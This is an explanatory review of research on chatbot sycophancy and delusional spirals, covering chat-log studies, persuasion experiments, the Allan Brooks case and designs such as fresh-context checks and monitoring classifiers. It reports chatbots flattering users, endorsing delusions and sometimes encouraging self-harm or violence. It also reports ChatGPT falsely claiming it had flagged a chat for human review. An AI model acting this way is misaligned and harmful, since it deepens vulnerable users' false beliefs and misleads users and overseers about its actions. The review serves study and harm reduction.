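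Another assumption is that every reply contains a new and independent fact. Real chatbots often repeat an argument in different words, and an ideal Bayesian would not count the repetition as new evidence. Anna's chatbot had no information about Tom except what she had told it, so a rational Anna would not have become more confident. The model fits a chatbot that finds articles for a worried parent better than it fits Anna's.

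### How often chatbots are sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models have a sycophancy rate of 50 to 70 percent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives more detail from the same study, which tested models on medical and mathematical questions. The models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent.

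These two figures give very different results. If the bot can invent facts, a rate of 0.58 puts the naive user's tipping point at about 57 percent belief, which she passes after one confirmation. At 0.147 there is no tipping point, and spirals require a long run of bad luck. Neither figure exactly measures sycophancy as the model defines it. Both concern answers that change when a user objects, while the model concerns which facts a bot selects to report. The lower figure also leaves out agreement with true opinions, which the model counts as sycophantic.

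### More than two possible answers

Chandra's user chooses between a true answer and a false one, while Batista and Griffiths allow many possible answers. In their model, a person tells the chatbot her current guess, and the chatbot makes up examples that fit it. She treats the examples as evidence about the world and becomes more confident, although they only reflect her guess. Across many users, each answer remains as popular as it was before, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

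An experiment tested this with 557 people, who had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. The first example was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence, and GPT-5.1 then gave another example. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points out of 100. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9 percent found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. Instructing the model to confirm the guesses gave similar results.

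The examples fitted the true rule, so selection alone misled people, as with Chandra's truthful bot. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" is also partly right, which a choice between true and false can't represent. But the task was a low-stakes game that took most people about five minutes, and people may respond differently when a belief matters to them.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that accounts of sycophancy focus on how chatbots strengthen particular beliefs. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other symptoms, such as spending too much time with a chatbot and withdrawing from friends. The woman whose companion bot took her side against her sister could stop phoning her sister without becoming certain of anything false.

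## What chat logs and experiments show about influence in each direction

The simulated users in the Bayesian model change their beliefs by a rule that researchers wrote. To learn how chatbots affect real people, researchers can study records of conversations or randomly assign people to different kinds of output. The available records cover months of chatting by people who came to harm, but researchers can't tell from them what would have happened without the chatbot. They can test this with experiments, but most experiments study paid volunteers in a single sitting.

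### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, which left 19 people and 391,562 messages. Two of the 19 account for almost half the messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

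Nine of the logs contain new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine contain discussions of whether the AI is sentient. One person wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, became attached to a character, and fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters in that character's voice. A chatbot's faulty account of physics helped convince another person that they had invented a way to see into the future, and they decided to notify space agencies. One participant, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

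The team defined 28 kinds of content, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled each message with the kinds it contained, using the three previous messages as context. To check the labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Gemini's labels matched the majority's 78 percent of the time, but it flagged too many messages. In the half of the sample drawn at random, Gemini flagged 49 messages and the human majority flagged 25.

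How much this matters depends on the label. The table shows how often some labels occurred, averaged over the 19 people, and how many of Gemini's flags a majority of the human checkers confirmed.

| Content of the message | Share of that speaker's messages | Flags confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
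| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could be several times too high. Moore and colleagues also count a chatbot's summary of what the user has said as a sign of sycophancy, although an accurate summary needn't be flattering. They had no ordinary chats for comparison, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o praised these users more than other users.

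The researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent. They also confirmed 82 messages about violence. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot then encouraged violence, 17 and 33 percent. Both are weakly supported, because only two people sent five or more of the violent messages, and a majority of the human reviewers confirmed only three of the ten flags for chatbot replies that encouraged violence.

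After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. These messages may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a chat may have been more likely to send them.

### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses the same logs to estimate how much each side's delusional messages affect what comes next. The only label it keeps for each message is whether the message endorses a delusion. Its statistical model estimates four effects: the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and each one's effect on its own later messages.

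Each path has a running total, which the model updates whenever the speaker at the receiving end writes a message:

new total = e^(−λ) × (old total + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ sets how fast the total shrinks. The model multiplies the total by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the message endorses a delusion. A single delusional message therefore adds β × e^(−λk) to the log-odds for the receiving speaker's k-th message after it, which multiplies the odds by e raised to that amount.

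The total shrinks once before it affects the first message. This matters most for the path from user to chatbot. Its strength of 5.68 is much larger than the 1.25 for the path from chatbot to user, but only 22 percent of it is left by the chatbot's first reply. The table gives the average estimates and the strength they imply after one, two and five messages from the receiving speaker, with percentages showing how much of the original strength is left.

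| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in messages | After 1 | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | odds × 3.5 (22%) | × 1.3 (5%) | × 1.003 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 (42%) | × 1.25 (18%) | × 1.02 (1.4%) |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 (75%) | × 1.8 (56%) | × 1.3 (23%) |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 (76%) | × 2.1 (58%) | × 1.4 (26%) |

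The estimated chance that a typical participant's message endorses a delusion is about 5 percent if neither the participant nor the chatbot has endorsed one earlier in the conversation, and about 8 percent if the chatbot has just done so. One delusional message from the participant raises the estimated chance that the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion from about 7 to 21 percent.

According to the paper, a chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot. The difference appears from about the third message, but both influences are almost gone by the fifth. Only each speaker's influence on itself lasts. A chatbot's remark can still matter much later if the user repeats the idea, because the repetition then becomes part of the user's influence on themselves.

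The researchers also calculated how much each path contributed across the actual conversations. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest, adding an average of 1.09 to the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. The user's influence on their own later messages averaged 0.39, the chatbot's influence on the user 0.38, and the user's influence on the chatbot 0.24. The chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds more than sevenfold for about a quarter of its messages, while the user's earlier messages did so for only 3 percent of user messages.

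A path of modest strength has the largest overall effect because its influence accumulates. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, each endorsement would arrive before the effect of the last had faded, and the estimates imply that the odds would eventually rise more than fiftyfold. If a user did the same, the chatbot's odds would rise only about fivefold, because the user's influence on the chatbot fades too quickly to accumulate. The chatbots in these logs also endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users did.

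"Self-influence" may be too strong a term for what the model measures. A conversation about telepathy will contain many delusional messages in a row because the subject stays the same, and the model does not measure the subject separately. Gemini also received the three previous messages with each one it labelled, so a plainly delusional message could have made it more likely to flag the next.

Experiments that removed a chatbot's earlier replies from the conversation history provide independent support for the chatbot's side. The user's side is harder to judge because the model resets all four totals to zero at the start of each conversation, even though a user's beliefs can last from one conversation to the next. The model therefore probably understates how long users hold a delusion.

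### Whether these users would have become deluded anyway

A rival explanation is that the 19 users would have become deluded anyway, and the chatbots only supplied the subject of their delusions. People have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. A paper from 1919 described patients who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to their beds, and later patients had delusions about radio and television.

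The researchers tested one version of this idea by removing the path from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The reduced model fitted the logs significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). A chatbot's recent messages therefore help to predict whether the user's next message will endorse a delusion, even after the model accounts for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality. With 390,000 messages, even a tiny improvement in fit would be statistically significant, so the estimated effect size is more informative than the test.

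Granger causality requires only that one thing comes before another and helps predict it, which can happen without any influence. Suppose a user who already believes that car number plates carry messages for him types "it happened again". The chatbot spells out the theory, and the user agrees in words that Gemini flags as delusional. The chatbot put the belief into words first, even though the user already held it. Such cases may be common, since chatbots tend to write at length and in full sentences, while many users don't.

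Errors in the labels could have a similar effect. Compared with human judgements, Gemini missed a fifth of the user messages that endorsed a delusion, and a third of the messages it flagged were flagged wrongly. The model's record of the user's history is therefore incomplete, and the chatbot's messages, which often echo the user, could substitute for some of what is missing. Something outside the chat, such as a manic episode or a night without sleep, could also have made both sides' messages more extreme as the hours passed.

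The logs are therefore evidence that a chatbot's replies affect what the user writes next. They can't show that any of the 19 would have stayed well with a different chatbot, or with none. They also leave out people who received the same replies and weren't harmed, because the researchers looked for people who had been. An experiment that tried to produce such delusions would provide stronger evidence, but it would be unethical.

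The rival explanation could also explain how a delusion starts but not how long it lasts. Many people have odd beliefs that never trouble them much. *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests that chatbots may make such beliefs clinically serious by keeping people preoccupied with them and strengthening their conviction. Someone who would have dropped an idea after a week might instead spend months discussing it with a chatbot. The logs are compatible with this account but don't test it, because the message labels don't measure how firmly users hold their beliefs.

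### How common such episodes are

We can't estimate how often harm occurs from nineteen people chosen because they reported it. The closest we have to a population figure is still OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 70,000 people for every 100 million. The estimate leaves out anyone whose messages don't reveal such symptoms.

Clinical records give a much smaller number. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. This is probably an undercount, because notes mention chatbots only if the subject comes up. Neither source shows how many delusions chatbots caused.

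### How a biased system changes people's own judgements

Randomized experiments give much firmer answers about influence on ordinary people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and say whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. When answers are inconsistent, such a program can improve its predictions by leaning towards the more common answer, which exaggerates a small bias.

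New participants then judged 300 groups each. For each group, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the participants' initial answers. In other versions of the experiment, participants saw answers from people instead of the program, or the researchers misdescribed the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | First answers of "more sad", first to last block | Changed their answer when the other disagreed |
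|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

People thus learned the program's bias and applied it to faces it hadn't yet judged for them. Both the content of the answers and the label on their source contributed. The label had a particularly large effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. They did so about a third of the time when they thought they were dealing with an AI, even if the answers came from other people.

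Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but influence ran in only one direction. One group's answers trained the program, a different group learned from it, and nobody fed the second group's answers back into the program. In a chat, the same person both influences the model and is influenced by it, which this experiment didn't test.

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm gave estimates about 25 points too high. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, and in a longer follow-up with 50 people the bias reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so the same kind of learning can improve a person's judgement as well as damage it.

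Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. They may have found it easier to admit learning from a system that seemed right. If chatbot users are similar, they will tend to underestimate how much a misleading chatbot has affected them.

A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into images. When the researchers asked it for financial managers, 85 percent of the pictures showed White men. People who had seen some of these pictures became more likely to pick a White man when asked which of six people was probably a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

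### How persuasive a chatbot can be, and for how long

The systems in those experiments gave answers without arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots meant to change people's minds. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

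The AI moved people about 13 points further towards the policy than the control chat did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them 8.3, even with weeks to prepare and cash prizes for the best. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

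The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI's replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also had little sense of when they were being misled, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

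Behaviour also changed in a separate experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 re-rated the policies. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

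This fading is much slower than the half-lives in the chat logs, but the two can't be compared directly because the logs track the wording of the next few messages and the follow-up measured a stated opinion. The follow-up also measured what was left of a brief exchange with an AI instructed to persuade. Most chatbot users don't face such an AI, but many talk to a chatbot every day and may start another conversation long before the effect of the last one has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues expect real-life effects to depend on how often people talk to such systems, which their experiments didn't vary.

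### Dialogues that weaken false beliefs

Persuasion can also correct an error. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their reasons. A model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed their reasons.

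In the second of two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 points after a conversation about it. In the control group, where people talked to an AI about something else, such as cats and dogs, it fell by 1.4 points. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23 percent leaned against it after discussing it, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. A single tailored message lowered confidence by 11.8 points, almost as much as a conversation.

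The first experiment used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the dialogue at a time to see which ones made it work. The unmodified dialogue reduced confidence by 10.9 points.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| The AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies, about half the length | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
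| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the ordinary one, though the groups were too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points. People seem to have changed their minds mainly because of the evidence. A warning that the AI wanted to persuade them didn't protect them much, if at all, which was harmless here because the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories. This result is less reassuring given Hackenburg's finding that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

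Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the dialogue. In their original version of the experiment, published in 2024, the reduction in belief had not faded after two months. The change in political attitudes in Hackenburg's study declined over time, but the two studies differ in subject and in the time before the follow-up. People may also be less likely to forget why a particular piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong than to forget a case for a policy.

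These results may not carry over to people like the 19 in the chat logs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. The conspiracy believers were also willing to read an argument against their view, whereas a user who wants her chatbot to agree can stop reading or start a new chat and ask again.

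## Designs that separate contexts and check answers from outside the conversation

An idea from an earlier exchange can get back into a chatbot's context window when the interface resends the user's old messages or the model's old replies, when the product inserts a line from memory, or when the user types the idea again. Designers can block some of these paths and send claims to a judge outside the conversation. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, tried rough versions of several of these measures in May 2025, while ChatGPT was persuading him that he had made a historic discovery.

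### Allan Brooks and two chatbots

According to *Man vs. Machine*, a Toronto Life profile by Milton (2026), Brooks watched a video about pi with his son on 6 May and then asked ChatGPT about it. The chatbot praised his remarks and helped him develop "chronoarithmics", a supposed mathematics in which numbers change over time. It then claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. Brooks warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and by the second week he was checking the street for agents before he went out. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words.

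Brooks had doubts throughout. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. The model probably had the theory and its own praise for it in the context window when it answered. Brooks also sent screenshots of the chat to four friends, who were enthusiastic. His brother, who hadn't followed the conversation, told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT explained away the brother's reaction.

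The complaint credits Google's Gemini with ending Brooks's belief in his discovery, as does Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025), citing the New York Times. Milton's account gives Gemini less credit. When Brooks first described his theory to it, Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius almost without precedent. On 24 May, having realised that his earlier questions had been leading, he opened a new chat with Gemini, presented the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance it was real was close to zero. He spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until he no longer believed ChatGPT, which then apologised.

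Gemini had not seen the ChatGPT conversation on either occasion, so switching to a different model was not enough the first time. The wording of his question probably made much of the difference. But by 24 May most of the experts he had written to had ignored him, which may have made him more careful with his question and more willing to accept a discouraging answer. We can't tell whether the same reply would have convinced him two weeks earlier.

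### A new conversation for each task

In a new conversation, the software does not resend the user's old messages or the model's old replies. System B, in the case report on a "second brain", relied on this. The main drawback is that the user has to explain the task again, and the model loses helpful facts along with harmful ones. GPT-5.2, for example, used the earlier turns to identify how unwell the fictional user Lee was.

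Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared a clean break with milder repairs. Seven small open models answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two factual tests. In the pressure condition, a simulated user first insisted more and more strongly on a particular wrong answer, for instance that toads aren't frogs. Shnaidman then applied a repair and measured how much of the pressure remained:

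residual influence = probability of the wrong answer after the repair − its probability in a clean conversation

Simply asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure often left a large residue. On the harder test, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer a probability 66 percentage points higher than in a clean conversation. A model counted as restored on a test only if its residue was within 2.5 points of zero and its accuracy and confidence were close to normal. Seven models and two tests give 14 model-test pairs.

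| Repair | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, a system instruction warns about it, or the model checks itself | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the history | 12 |
| The software removes all the pressure | 14 |

The perfect score for removal is unsurprising, because what remains is nearly the same as the clean conversation. The results of partial removal are more useful. In five pairs with a large residue, Shnaidman removed the pressure bit by bit, and the answers improved along the way but returned to normal only when all the pressure was gone. If chat products behave similarly, Anna couldn't rely on deleting only the message in which she first mentioned Tom's annoyance.

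Adding trustworthy evidence also worked well, even with the pressure left in the context window. In Shnaidman's tests, it raised average accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 percent. The tests supplied the evidence, so in practice this repair requires someone who already has reliable information. For Anna, the equivalent would be pasting in an automatic reply showing that Tom was on leave.

Brooks's records contain more than one ChatGPT conversation, so opening a new chat did not by itself end his belief. OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory the month before, and he could also bring the theory back himself. Nolan reports that Adler nevertheless recommends that companies nudge users to end long chats and start new ones. A nudge is easy to add, but the user can ignore it, and Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT.

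### Trimming the history or replacing it with a summary

A product can also continue the same conversation but remove part of its history, for example by dropping the model's replies and keeping the user's messages. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that compares a full transcript with one that lacks the earlier replies. It warns that removing replies also shortens the context and moves the remaining messages, so a better answer wouldn't prove that the replies had made the original answer worse. In Anna's case, deleting the model's reply would still leave the copy of its claim in her second message.

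Another option is compaction, in which software replaces the history with a shorter version. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the usual trigger:

length of the history ≥ α × maximum length of the context

If α is 0.8 and the maximum is a million tokens, compaction starts at 800,000 tokens. The model then works from the short version and, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, no longer sees anything the software left out. According to *LANTERN* (2026), details are especially likely to be lost. A port number may turn into "configured the database", and an error code into "fixed a bug".

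A summary can also lose the user's doubts. A typical instruction for writing summaries, which *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses as its baseline, requires whatever would help continue the conversation, including what the user has done and what needs to happen next. It doesn't require who first made a claim or what supports it. A summary of Brooks's chats written this way might list breaking standard encryption as done and notifying two agencies as still to do. That would keep the error but omit the 50 times he doubted it. Shnaidman's neutral summary came with an instruction not to treat the user's claims as verified evidence, which may help explain why it worked for most of the models.

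Tests of summary quality can miss this problem. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an annotator lists the information needed to continue a task, without seeing the summary, and then marks each item as preserved, omitted, distorted or uncertain. This is a sensible way to find lost instructions, but it compares the summary only with the history. If the history contains a claim that Tom is annoyed, a summary that repeats the claim will score well even if it is false.

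Summaries can also lose a user's safeguards. *Lost in Context Compaction* is about side constraints, which are conditions that apply alongside the main task. If Brooks had begun by asking ChatGPT to warn him whenever he got carried away, the first summary could have omitted that request. *You don't need long context* (2026) notes that compacting a history that already contains a summary loses even more information.

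The same paper suggests keeping every message in a record outside the context window and giving the model a tool to read selected parts. This would help with containment because the model could trace "Tom is annoyed" back to Anna's guess. But the model would have to use the tool to do so, and each passage it retrieved would put old text back in the window.

### Memory by project, temporary chats and deletion

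A product can divide memory into compartments so that facts from one project don't appear in another, but facts can still carry over between chats within a project. Anna's emails to Tom and her invitations for the planning group would probably both belong to a project called "work", so the saved line about Tom would appear in both. All of Brooks's chronoarithmics could also have fitted into one project. Finer compartments would help, but the user would have to sort every chat and repeat more background.

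A temporary chat goes further if it neither draws on memory nor adds to it. If the software only stops saving, the chat can still receive everything the product has stored about the user. A new error can also carry into later conversations if the software stops reading memory but keeps saving to it.

Deletion removes an entry only if it covers every copy. It also tends to come too late, because users rarely delete a belief they still consider true. Brooks had no reason to erase ChatGPT's notes on his theory until he stopped believing it, and by then the notes were less dangerous.

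The evidence that limiting memory would help comes from model outputs. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile made three of the five models more likely to side with the user, so answers should be more critical without the profile. The researchers suggest giving users control over personalisation, pinning the memory profile at the top of the chat, and showing which details the software used for each answer. They also suggest comparing a long-context answer with one the model writes without the conversation history. If only the long-context answer supports the user, the history has probably affected it. This comparison doesn't require another company's model, but it does require generating an extra answer each time, and it would miss an error that appears in both versions.

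### Narrow outputs

Designers can also limit what the model can write. They might have it choose a category from a fixed list, return a number, or show sources without commentary. A fixed list caps how much the model can convey in one answer, because a choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three.

The limit restricts how much information an answer carries, but even a very short answer can influence people. If Brooks had asked whether his theory was real, a single "yes" could have kept him going for days. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a program that only judged faces as more sad or more happy passed its bias on to people, and in Batista and Griffiths's, sets of three numbers were enough to mislead people.

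Showing sources without commentary has the same weakness, because someone or something still has to choose the sources. In Chandra's simulation, a bot limited to true facts still misled some simulated users by picking facts that supported their opinions. A search that returns evidence on both sides, regardless of the user's opinion, would be safer than one that looks for evidence to support that opinion.

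Narrow outputs do seem useful for limiting a model's influence to one subject. In Milton's account, many of the new directions came from ChatGPT. It suggested that the theory might apply to cryptography, told Brooks which agencies to contact and proposed a new job title for his LinkedIn page. Later it claimed to have decoded a signal from deep space. A tool that could only mark a proof as valid, invalid or unclear could have been wrong about the proof, but it couldn't have introduced these other ideas. It also couldn't have explained pi to him, which was all he wanted at the start.

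### The fresh-context check

In a fresh-context check, a model or person who hasn't seen the conversation judges a claim that came out of it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a version for documents and computer code:

1. A user and a model produce a piece of work in one conversation.
2. The user takes out the finished text and leaves the conversation behind.
3. A model in a new session receives only that text and a standard prompt, which asks it to look for factual errors, contradictions and omissions, among other things.
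4. The user takes the findings back and corrects the work.

The paper reported that the fresh session found errors better than the original one did, but a later analysis by its author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), weakens that result. The analysis used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. It compared the sessions by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real. The fresh session scored 28.6 percent and the original session 27.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The original session also saw the request behind the work, so conversation history was not the only difference between the two.

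Song then tried models from other companies as reviewers. GPT-5.4 did about as well as a fresh session of the model that had written the material, and a cheaper Gemini model did no better. But the models found partly different errors. Pairing a review by the original model in a fresh session with one by another model caught 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the original model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer.

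The study has not gone through peer review, and the records for the original model don't include its raw output. Song had to discard one run because most of its findings also appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Planted errors in a tutorial are easier to define than a mistaken belief about a colleague. Still, the results suggest that a fresh session does not guarantee that a model will catch errors, since even the best pair missed more than 40 percent of them.

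### Why a second opinion may repeat the first

Models from different companies have usually learned from much of the same public writing, often through similar training methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With three wrong options, the rate expected by chance is 33 percent. Larger and more accurate models made even more similar errors.

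A hypothetical example shows how much the independence of a second model matters. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a theory is true and consults a model that endorses 90 percent of true theories and 30 percent of false ones. The model's endorsement triples the odds to 3 to 1. If a second model is equally accurate and fully independent, its endorsement triples them again, to 9 to 1. But if the second model endorses 95 percent of the true theories that the first endorsed and 60 percent of the false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, to a little under 5 to 1.

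The user's framing can remove even that benefit. If a request presents a theory as a breakthrough and the second model accepts whatever the request assumes, the model's endorsement provides no information. United Nations University's 2026 essay *The Invisible Handshake* argues that passing one model's output to another also passes on its assumptions and confidence, which creates an "illusion of independent validation". The essay offers no data, but Brooks's first exchange with Gemini fits its argument well. So does the response of his four friends, who had no training data in common with ChatGPT but saw the theory through screenshots of its replies.

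Song mentions an earlier pilot in which models checked a piece of work in stages. Later stages that could see the earlier conclusions only confirmed them. But withholding information doesn't always help. Hiding the original requirements from the reviewers slightly raised the two Gemini models' scores but not GPT-5.4's, and Song didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

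A useful check for Anna would leave out both her guess and the chatbot's reply. She could write that a colleague hasn't answered two emails and ask what might explain it. If the model suggests illness, leave or a full inbox, she has explanations that the first conversation didn't give her. But she has to think of asking this way, and she may see no need to if she is sure that Tom is annoyed. Software could extract the claim and rephrase it neutrally for her, although a model that does this after reading the whole chat may keep the chat's framing.

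### Classifiers that follow a whole conversation

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "excessive agreement" or "none". Unlike a fresh reviewer, it can read the whole conversation and detect patterns that no single reply reveals. This is useful in cases like that of the woman whose companion bot took her side against her sister for a year. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), presented as a feasibility study, tested a classifier that looks for signs that a user is forming a one-sided bond with a chatbot. A second model, Claude Opus 4.1, judged each user message and each reply several times, with all the preceding dialogue as context.

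This second model reads the same history as the chatbot, so the history might mislead it too. But it has to label the conversation rather than continue it, and that difference can matter. For example, Gemini recognised Lee's delusions only after Nicholls and colleagues asked it to assess its own performance.

Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The complaint reproduces his chart.

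| What the classifier looks for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The figures in Milton's article match these after rounding. They don't describe the whole episode, because Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. The chart also has no figures for ordinary chats, and 86 percent is less striking if the classifiers flag half of all friendly replies. Still, a signal this persistent could have prompted someone to look at the conversation.

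Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The complaint alleges that OpenAI's safeguards either failed or were not in use for such conversations, so it is unclear whether the classifiers ran on Brooks's chats at the time. OpenAI replied to Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

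A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it claimed to have marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this and couldn't tell whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

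False alarms limit what a company can do with a classifier. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 665 and wrongly flag 9,993, or about 15 false alarms for each correct flag. Brooks's lawsuit demands that ChatGPT automatically report delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts. At that error rate, most of the reports would be mistaken, and they would reveal private conversations. Suggesting a new chat would be a weaker response, but it would do little harm to users flagged by mistake.

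### Which paths each design cuts

The table compares the designs by the paths an idea might take back into the context window. The model's own earlier text is part of the conversation history, but it has a separate column because software can remove it while keeping the user's messages. "Open" means the design does not change that path.

| Design | Conversation history (user's messages) | Memory | Model's own earlier text | Reader who retypes the idea |
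|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation with memory on | Cut | Open | Cut, unless memory repeats it | Open |
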